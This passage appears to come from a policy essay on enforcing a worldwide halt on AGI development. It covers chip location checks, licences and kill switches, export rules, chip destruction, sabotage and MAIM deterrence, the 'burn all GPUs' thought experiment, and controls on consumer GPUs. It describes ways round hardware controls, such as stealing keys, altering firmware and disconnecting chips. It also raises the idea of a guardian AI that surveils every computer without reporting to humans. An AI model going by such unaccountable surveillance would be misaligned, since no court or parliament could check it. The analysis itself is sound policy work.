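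The simplest mechanism checks a chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is less than 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is nearly twice as far.

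A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. However, someone who copied the secret key could answer from anywhere, and a disconnected chip wouldn't answer. Internet traffic also takes indirect routes, which makes the distance estimates less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius has about twice the area of Greater London. That may be precise enough to enforce an export ban, but not to identify the building a chip is in.

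A time-limited licence works without a permanent connection. The chip leaves the factory with permission to run for a set time or perform a set number of operations, and a protected counter keeps track. Before the counter runs out, the owner asks the licensing body for more. If the body agrees, it sends a short file signed with its secret key, and the chip checks the signature before resetting the counter. Each file names one chip and works only once. If the body refuses, the chip locks itself or slows down when the counter runs out.

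The licence has to expire before the cluster could finish a forbidden run. Under the draft's limit, that means less than 12 days for a cluster of 1,000 H100s and less than three hours for one of 100,000. With licences that short, a data centre would depend on the licensing body's computers as much as on its electricity supply.

With remote disabling, the controlling body sends the chip a signed order to stop. An owner who expects the order can unplug the network cable first, so this is most useful against someone taken by surprise. A licence is more reliable for the blocker because the chip eventually stops working if it receives no renewal.

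Only location checks are in real use. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia had sold about 7 million chips of its two main generations outside China by October 2025, so the tool covers perhaps 1 per cent of them. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (younger cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It gave no start date.

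| Mechanism | State in late 2026 | Chips already sold | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps and speed limits | Parts exist; no proven system for a treaty | Can be added from outside | Train with less communication |
| Location checks | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | Software can add them if the owner cooperates | Disconnect the chip or steal its key |
| Time-limited licences | Not in general use on AI chips | New firmware might add a weak version | Alter the firmware or reset the counter |
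| Remote disabling | Nvidia says its GPUs have no such feature | New firmware might add a weak version | Disconnect the chip first |

Nvidia has already tried to stop customers using its chips for one task. In 2021 it sold gaming cards that halved their speed when they detected Ethereum mining. It soon accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 outsiders had published software that removed it from nearly all of them. These were consumer cards, and Nvidia could have protected them better. But the people attacking them only wanted to mine cryptocurrency, while a rival seeking AGI could have a government's engineers working to remove the limits on its chips.

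Newer data-centre chips have stronger protection, but attackers can still get round it. In October 2025 American researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to read secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. They used the keys to bypass protections that also covered Nvidia GPUs. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a chip's owner always has.

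Scher and colleagues cite an earlier study, which estimated that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop if they had to give good protection against a capable state that tries to cheat secretly and fears being caught. Weaker options might be ready in months. More than a year after that study, Scher and colleagues had seen little progress and still thought the work would take two to five years from then. They hoped that retrofitting existing chips would take one or two years if someone was already tracking them.

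If chipmaking continued, new chips with locks would soon outnumber the old ones. A blocker who halted production today would prevent that replacement and have to rely on retrofits or inspectors for as long as the existing chips lasted. This is a reason to start building secure mechanisms into chips before a halt, even if nobody has yet agreed how to use them.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some tracking by law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

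The act would require the Commerce Department to mandate a way to check whether exported AI chips had gone to a forbidden destination. The strongest option would make a GPU signal its location when it came online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The department could instead accept inspections or statements from companies, but relying on these alone would be unwise after the Super Micro case.

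Rehman objects to the deadlines. The Commerce Department would have a year to bring in the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the law passed this month, those mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030. Suspected tampering would have to be reported to the department, but a record of where every exported chip went would be optional. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could help verify a later treaty.

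The act would do little about chips in American data centres, where most of the world's AI computing power is. It could apply to some older chips abroad, because the March text also covers chips that change hands within a foreign country.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about his account. Nvidia's use of signal delays in Fleet Intelligence makes the claim of infeasibility rather hard to defend, at least for rough locations.

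The company has a stronger objection to kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who stole the controlling key might be able to disable everyone's computers, including hospitals'. Reber compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to listen in. A researcher soon found a flaw in it, and the project failed. Nvidia also risks losing customers. Days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

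A location check doesn't have to include the power to disable the chip, so much of Reber's argument doesn't apply to it. Designers could split the key to a kill switch among several holders, but if the United States and China both had to approve an order to disable chips, the country breaking the treaty could veto it. If both had to approve every licence renewal, either could shut down the other's AI industry by refusing. The draft treaty would let its Executive Council disable chips when it couldn't verify compliance, but each country can veto the Council's decisions.

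Nvidia now says it wants to help. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators on 3 December that Fleet Intelligence would help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He conceded at the hearing that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The senators were concerned with export bans. A tracker can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not whether someone is using it to train AGI there.

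### Chips for rent

A rival can rent chips over the internet instead of buying them. Rented chips are the easiest to take away, because the data centre can close an account in minutes. But until recently, a Chinese company that American export controls stopped from buying Nvidia's best chips could often use them legally in another country.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance". The US government calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations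 a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 points, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

At half of peak speed, 760 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in about 15 days. A threshold that high makes sense for slowing China's largest AI companies, but a treaty would need a much lower one. The rule adds together the computing at data centres that operate as one, so an owner can't avoid it by splitting a service between two buildings. A customer might still get around it by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected companies.

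Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. Nvidia has reportedly begun asking neoclouds who their customers are before allocating chips. While buyers are queuing for its products, this gives Nvidia considerable power over what happens after a sale. That power would be weaker in a glut and would largely disappear if chip production stopped.

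The rule also depends on knowing who the customer really is. A Chinese company could rent through a foreign firm with no obvious connection to it. Under a worldwide halt, the customer's nationality would matter much less, because the data centre would have to check every customer's work.

### Cutting the power and scrapping the chips

If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is computing, Article VII requires the data centre to switch its chips off. Checking that chips are off is far easier than checking that they are being used only as permitted. A hundred hidden chips among 10,000 running ones add only 1 per cent to the electricity use, which might pass for normal variation, but their 70 kilowatts would be obvious in a hall where all the chips should be off. Inspectors could lock the breakers, seal the racks and leave cameras and meters behind. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals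 on nuclear equipment and material.

The owner could break the seals and restart within weeks, so a careful blocker would also remove parts, preferably the network switches, because the racks can't train a large model together without them. Treaty members could store their switches in one another's countries. A country that left the treaty would then have to make or smuggle in replacements, which might take only months if it had a large electronics industry.

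Destroying chips has a more lasting effect than restricting them or switching them off, and the physical work is fairly easy. Destroying the stockpiles that members of the chemical weapons treaty had declared took 26 years, partly because burning nerve agent safely is slow and dangerous. AI chips, by contrast, can go through an industrial shredder. If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were all in eight-chip servers of about 130 kilograms each, the servers would weigh 325,000 tonnes in total. The world discards almost 200 times that weight of electronics every year.

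Paying the owners would be harder. At the 2025 price of $31,000 per H100, compensation would cost about $620 billion. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use but requires it to pay.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that the right chips were shredded. A dishonest owner might hand over broken accelerators with false serial numbers and keep the working ones. The draft forbids owners to destroy chips without supervision, requires a certificate for each destruction and bans salvaging parts. Inspectors should also test some chips at random before they are shredded, because the fragments are poor evidence of what was destroyed.

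### Sabotage and air strikes

A blocker that can't get into the building may try to damage it from outside. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which broke about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran soon replaced them. A similar attack on a data centre could disrupt the cooling or secretly corrupt a training run, so that the developer spent months training a model that didn't work. But a developer that still had its chips and saved copies of its work could start again.

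Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state about to gain a decisive lead in AI would frighten its rivals into sabotaging its project. Every great power would therefore know that an attempt to rush to superintelligence would probably fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

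Under MAIM, states would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. MAIM's proponents think a rough form of this already exists, and want states to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. MAIM is easier to start than the MIRI plan because it needs no treaty or trust. MIRI's drafters also want to make attacks easier, by gathering chips in known places, but they don't require remote sites because they think most data centres could be shut down without much harm to people nearby.

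Deterrence requires each state to see what the other is doing. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but large training runs look much alike, and nobody knows which will produce something dangerous. A state that waits for clear evidence may attack too late, while one that attacks early may start a war over an ordinary commercial model. The threat of attack is also strongest against giant data centres and nearly useless against a small, hidden AGI project.

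In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. These were general cloud sites, and the strikes weren't meant to prevent AGI, but they showed that fairly cheap weapons can put a modern data centre out of action.

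An attacker can put a data centre out of action without destroying its chips. The easiest targets are the transformers and cooling equipment outside. Large transformers can take two years or more to replace, but the owner could move the surviving accelerators to another building. The attacker would have to burn or flatten every hall to destroy them all. A government that expected an attack could put its cluster under a mountain, but it would still have to get rid of the heat, about 14 megawatts for a site with 10,000 H100s, and an attacker could aim at the vents.

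Strikes therefore delay a rival, and they work best against a weak country with one large site. Even a successful strike on the United States or China could start a nuclear war.

### An AI that burns every GPU

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the first group to build a controllable AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an uncontrolled one. His usual example was to "burn all GPUs", using microscopic machines to find and destroy them across the world.

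Yudkowsky said in the same passage that he didn't advocate this. He said that having to find every GPU in a complicated world would make the AI needlessly hard to align (give the goals its makers intended). He chose the example because people would object to any real plan, and called it a "mild overestimate" of the power needed. It is best read as a thought experiment about how capable a guardian AI would have to be.

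Machines that could destroy every GPU would find the sixteen chips in an office cupboard as easily as the 100,000 in Virginia, which no inspector can do. Every project that relied on GPUs would stop at once, including secret government ones. Much else would stop too, since nearly every phone and laptop contains some kind of GPU.

Taken literally, the act would miss a lot of AI hardware that isn't a GPU, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, Huawei's Ascends and the processors in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. A sensible version would include all accelerators, but ordinary processors would still survive, along with the weights of existing models on hard disks, the published research and the people who understand it.

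The fabs would survive too, and they would quickly replace the destroyed chips. Nvidia's output in 2026 averages about 63,000 H100-equivalents a day. At that rate, Nvidia alone could replace the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents sold by autumn 2026 in less than two years, and millions of chips would already be partly finished on the day of the burning. One day's output, running together, could pass the MIRI draft's limit in four and a half hours.

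So the AI would have to stop production as well. It could wreck the fabs and the lithography machines, but that would delay modern chips only until people rebuilt, which might take a decade or more. Or it could destroy each new accelerator as it appeared, but then it would have to keep watch permanently, with machines everywhere.

In a *Time* article in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to shut down all the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and keep lowering the limit on training compute as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at the risk of war. He meant that states should use force to uphold an international agreement, and he has rejected violence by individuals. In a 2025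 book, he and Nate Soares suggested monitoring anyone with more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024, half the number that MIRI's draft would exempt.

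## Would ordinary computers have to be controlled too?

The controls described so far apply to AI accelerators. People also own billions of gaming cards, laptops, consoles and phones that can do the same kind of arithmetic more slowly. A blocker can ignore these machines if AGI needs a giant cluster, but not if the computing requirements fall so far that Yudkowsky's lone hacker could build it in a basement.

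### How a home computer compares with an H100

The table compares an H100 with Nvidia's top gaming card, the laptop version of that card, Sony's most powerful console and a typical high-end phone. The gaming card's speeds come from *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*. The laptop version's speeds are scaled from its 4-bit rating in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*. The phone figures are approximate.

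| | H100 | RTX 5090 card | RTX 5090 laptop | PlayStation 5 Pro | High-end phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 419 or 838 | 225 or 450 | 300 | 40 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB | 16 GB | 12 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.58 TB/s | 0.08 TB/s |
| Fastest link to another chip or machine, both directions together | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 20 GB/s | 0.25 GB/s | under 3 GB/s |

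The lower speed for the card and the laptop applies when the chip adds up its results at higher precision, as training usually requires. At that lower speed, the RTX 5090 is about a fifth as fast as an H100. The console and phone figures are for whole-number arithmetic, which works well for running a finished model but poorly for training one.

The gaps in memory and link speed hinder training most. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight for the weight itself, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. An RTX 5090 therefore has room to train about 2 billion weights, and an H100 about 5 billion. A larger model has to be split across several chips, which exchange results at every step. If a model has 35 billion weights and each chip must send two bytes of corrections per weight, sending those 70 gigabytes takes about a sixth of a second over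 an H100's links and one second over an RTX 5090's. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need nearly eight hours per step, so 10,000 steps would take about nine years.

Running a model for one person depends mainly on memory bandwidth. To produce each token, the chip has to fetch every weight it uses from memory, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights used for each token

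A model that uses all of its 30 billion weights for every token has to read 15 gigabytes from memory per token if each weight is stored in four bits. This limits an RTX 5090 to about 120 tokens a second and an H100 to about 220, a much smaller gap than the one in arithmetic speed. The H100's lead widens when it serves hundreds of users at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them. A home card is therefore reasonable for running one copy of a model but poorly suited to running a thousand.

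### How much computing power sits in people's homes?

Nobody publishes a count of the gaming cards in use, but sales figures allow a rough estimate. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* puts desktop card shipments at 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, the most since early 2022, and 11.2 million in the third. If makers shipped an average of 10 million cards a quarter over the past five years and four fifths of those still work, people own about 160 million working cards.

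Most of these cards are far weaker than an RTX 5090. The popular RTX 4060 has about 6 per cent of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, and the older RTX 3080 about 12 per cent. If the average card has a tenth of an H100's speed, together they come to 16 million H100-equivalents, equivalent to two fifths of the accelerators sold by autumn 2026.

That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. With 100 million cards at 5 per cent of an H100 each, the total is 5 million, and with 200 million at 15 per cent it is 30 million. Laptops and consoles would add to it. (Epoch AI's view that gaming cards and minor accelerators make up less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power presumably counts only cards that do AI work.)

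The combined computing power of ordinary computers is large, but hardly anyone owns much of it. A single RTX 5090, training at half its maximum speed of 419 trillion operations a second, would take 18 months to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. It would take about 150 years to reach the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴.

The draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents could still cover places that don't do AI work, such as a large internet café. It applies to all the chips in one building, whatever their owner uses them for, and 160 average gaming cards would reach it. The café might then have to register as an AI cluster and move its machines to a monitored data centre. The drafters would surely want to exempt cafés, but a rival could then disguise a building full of gaming computers as one, so someone would have to visit exempt sites to check how the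 computers were being used.

### A state that stockpiles gaming cards

The cards become more dangerous when one buyer collects many of them. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* simulates how many high-end cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035 in three scenarios. In the first, they import cards legally but hold back enough to avoid provoking tighter controls. In the second, they spend as much as they can while the market stays open, which IAPS considers implausible and treats as an upper bound. In the third, better enforcement closes part of the market, so they have to smuggle some of the cards. IAPS also reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts on distributed computing to judge how well such cards would train large models.

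In the simulations, the stockpile reached hundreds of thousands of gaming cards, or even millions, over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut it by about two thirds. IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025 and five times faster by 2035, with the gap widening because data-centre chips were improving more quickly. Gaming cards also had unsuitable driver software, fitted poorly in server racks and had no warranty for data-centre use, but a large engineering effort could probably overcome these problems. A high-end card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and offered three to six times as much theoretical speed for the money.

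Such a stockpile would have been enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twenty times the MIRI draft's limit. The stockpile would not have kept China level with the leading American companies, however, and IAPS expected it to amount to a fifth or less of the computing power from China's own AI chips.

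IAPS apparently wrote in 2024, since it asked Congress to approve a budget request for fiscal year 2025. It thought the choice to stockpile would depend mainly on whether China had good chips of its own, and also on smuggling and foreign cloud services. All of these have since given Chinese companies better options. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which equals about 2 million gaming cards at IAPS's ratio of three cards to one H100. Huawei will make somewhat more than that in 2026 alone. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) appeared in December 2026 beside a report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving their chip budgets to domestic suppliers. IAPS may also have overestimated the training compute for GPT-5, since OpenAI used less for it than for its predecessor,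 GPT-4.5.

A worldwide halt would make the stockpile attractive again by removing the better options. If a million gaming cards train as fast as 333,000 H100s, they could pass the draft's limit in under an hour and perform 10²⁷ FLOP in five weeks. They would also draw about 575 megawatts before cooling, so intelligence services would find the site as easily as any other giant data centre. Inspectors could therefore stop it without searching homes, but they would have to treat a warehouse of gaming cards as seriously as a warehouse of H100s.

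### Joining computers over the internet

A rival might instead try to connect computers over the internet without moving them. The largest published training run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2026, half of the draft's limit. It is weak evidence of what home computers could do, because training a model with 72 billion weights by the usual method takes more than a terabyte of memory, and a gaming card has 32 gigabytes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that training spread over many small sites weakens rules based on cluster size, and recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

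### What already runs at home

Home computers already run fairly capable models. On 4 December 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (*35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发*, 2026). This fits the model's size, since 35 billion four-bit weights take up 17.5 gigabytes. A current gaming card can produce more than 100 tokens a second with it (Europa Press, *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-35B-A3B*, 2026). In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model of similar size for laptops and home computers (Open Magazine, *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop*).

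The new Qwen model scores 25 on a broad index of ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Two small commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, score 28 and 37. In October, the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, and the best downloadable models of any size scored 32 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

These scores are hard to convert into a delay. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. The same doubt applies to downloadable models of every size. Epoch AI estimated that they were an average of four months behind closed models in the first part of 2026. But when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October to rely mostly on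 tests that developers can't see, the gap between the leader and the best open model widened from 3 points to 12. Some of that increase may be due to harder tasks rather than tuning.

People who use these models for work are more cautious about them than the scores would suggest. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes running earlier Qwen models in a small software business. The professional graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still wouldn't trust the models unsupervised because they sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made things up, especially when shrunk to fit a consumer card.

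Larger models can also run on ordinary machines, but slowly. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reports on software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model on a computer with 25 gigabytes of working memory. It is slow because most of the model has to stay on disk. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 graphics card will match GLM 5.2, a large Chinese open model, in roughly 18 months. Osman works in local AI and has a stake in that prediction. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a sense of what such a model could do. It describes how GLM 5.3, a later version, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

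None of these models is AGI, and a blocker couldn't recall them. Alibaba's licence lets anyone download, modify and sell the new Qwen. Future releases are easier to influence because they depend on a few companies. DeepSeek, for example, has just set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models.

### What would control of personal devices take?

A blocker that decided to go further would have five main options.

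| Control | Which devices it reaches | Intrusion on ordinary owners | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | New cards and computers | Small | Any state at home; a coalition in most of the world |
| Limits on new chips | New devices | Small to moderate | A state with power over the few chip designers, mainly the US |
| Locked firmware | New devices, and old ones that take the update | Large | The same state, plus courts willing to punish tampering |
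| Licensed software | Devices that use mainstream software | Large | Lawmakers in nearly every country |
| Monitoring every device | Every device that stays connected | Extreme | Very powerful police forces everywhere, or a guardian AI |

Sales records would be the easiest control to introduce. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the desktop graphics card market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*, so one company and its distributors could provide most of the records. Governments would look for bulk buyers, since it takes 38 to 76 RTX 5090s to match sixteen H100s, depending on which of the card's two speeds they count. Ordinary customers would notice little more than an identity check.

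The United States has tried something similar with cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine. Since 2006, buyers have had to show identification and sign a log. Police found far fewer home drug laboratories at first, but the number rose again within a few years as cooks recruited many people to buy small amounts. A register of gaming cards would probably also work best against buyers in a hurry. It would miss most of the 160 million cards already sold, which people often pass on privately.

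Limits on new chips would make each device less useful for AI. Nvidia has already done this with the RTX 5090 D, its version of the RTX 5090 for China, which has the same graphics performance but about 29 per cent less peak AI speed. A blocker might do better to cap memory and the speed of links, because training a large model needs those most.

How much memory a graphics card has is partly a commercial choice. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* notes that the RTX 5090 uses the same piece of silicon as a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, which has more transistors than an H100. But owners can change the memory later. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops fitting gaming cards with better memory chips, so any limit on memory would have to be built into the silicon itself.

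The limit is also hard to define. IAPS advised the US government to keep considering whether a maker had designed or marketed a chip for data centres, because designers could get round every precise technical definition IAPS knew of. Games increasingly use neural networks to draw images, as Nvidia advertised in a 2025 presentation on the RTX 5090's design, so a cap on AI speed would make some games worse. According to CSET, chip designers are also adding circuits for multiplying matrices to general-purpose processors, and US export limits on performance have begun to apply to some of these processors. A rule for gaming cards would therefore have to be extended to the processors in laptops and servers.

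Locked firmware would stop a device from running programs its maker hadn't approved. Games consoles already work this way. Sony originally let PlayStation 3 owners install the Linux operating system, and in 2010 a US Air Force laboratory built a supercomputer out of 1,760 of the consoles. That same year Sony removed that option with a software update. Consoles without the update could still run Linux, but the laboratory could no longer count on finding replacements. By early 2011 the lock had failed, because hackers had published the key Sony used to approve software.

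A government could pay for stronger locks than Sony used to protect its games business. But a lock on a general-purpose computer would also have to distinguish forbidden training from weather models, video editing and homework, which use much of the same arithmetic. The simplest solution is to let the computer's maker approve every program, but that would give a few companies and their governments power over everything people do with a computer.

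Licensed software would put the restriction in drivers, operating systems or the programs people use to train models. Nvidia's driver licence already forbids customers to use gaming cards in data centres, but IAPS still found signs that Chinese companies used them for AI. Nvidia would have to enforce the licence as a contract, which it could hardly do against a secret project. For stronger control, governments would have to ban the free alternatives to licensed software, and copies of those are already on millions of computers. In the United States, such a ban would also face a constitutional challenge, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the right to free speech protects source code.

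Monitoring every device is the only option on the list that tries to cover old machines too. Apple's experience suggests that people would object. In 2021 the company announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them. Critics warned that governments would demand searches for other things, and Apple dropped the plan the following year, even though few causes have more public support than fighting child abuse.

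False alarms would be a serious problem even if people accepted the monitoring. Suppose a program watches a billion computers and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of them each year. The police would then have 10,000 innocent suspects. If ten people were training something forbidden and the program caught them all, only about one suspect in a thousand would be guilty. To find the guilty ones, the police would in practice have to search homes. They might still miss all ten, because the program can't send a report from a computer that never goes online.

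A guardian AI would differ most from a government in how it monitored ordinary computers. Goertzel's nanny and Yudkowsky's Sysop could examine a billion machines thoroughly, and might not have to tell any human what they saw. A guardian with a limited mandate could in principle ignore everything except attempts to build AGI. But computer owners' privacy would depend entirely on the guardian keeping to that mandate, which no court or parliament could easily check.

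### Can a blocker leave them alone?

For now, a treaty can probably leave ordinary computers uncontrolled. One gaming card would take lifetimes to reach the draft's limit, and anyone who collects enough cards to go faster has to buy, house and power them like any other cluster. The number of cards in use may also stop growing. Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) forecasts that sales will fall by about 9 per cent a year to 2028, and *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) reports that AI companies' demand for memory is squeezing the gaming market. Any treaty also needs public support, and voters who would accept inspectors in a data centre may not accept software that monitors their children's laptops.

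Ordinary computers would become a problem if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The table shows how long it would be before one RTX 5090 could train, in a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. The yearly rates of decline are the low, standard and high estimates discussed earlier.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP | Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP |
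|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 11 years | 26 years |
| 3-fold | 4.6 years | 11 years |
| 10-fold | 2.2 years | 5.2 years |

These times are rough. Better gaming cards would shorten them, but the card's small memory could lengthen them a lot, because a capability may need more weights than the card can train. If Byrnes is right that a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, with about 6 × 10²² FLOP, then once someone discovered how, an existing RTX 5090 could do the training in about nine years.

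Home computers would become a problem much sooner by running a finished AGI than by training one. Byrnes estimates that running one takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, half of what an RTX 5090 can sustain. If that is anywhere near right and the weights leaked, a blocker would need to control gaming cards within days. None of the five options works that quickly, so the blocker's best protection is to prevent anyone from training such a model.

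Scher and colleagues want to keep the requirements from falling by restricting the research that lowers them. Their draft treaty would ban work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and watch for new methods in the training runs the treaty still allows. This would intrude heavily on the researchers, but far less overall than watching a billion computers.

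I would expect such a ban to slow research much more than it stops it.
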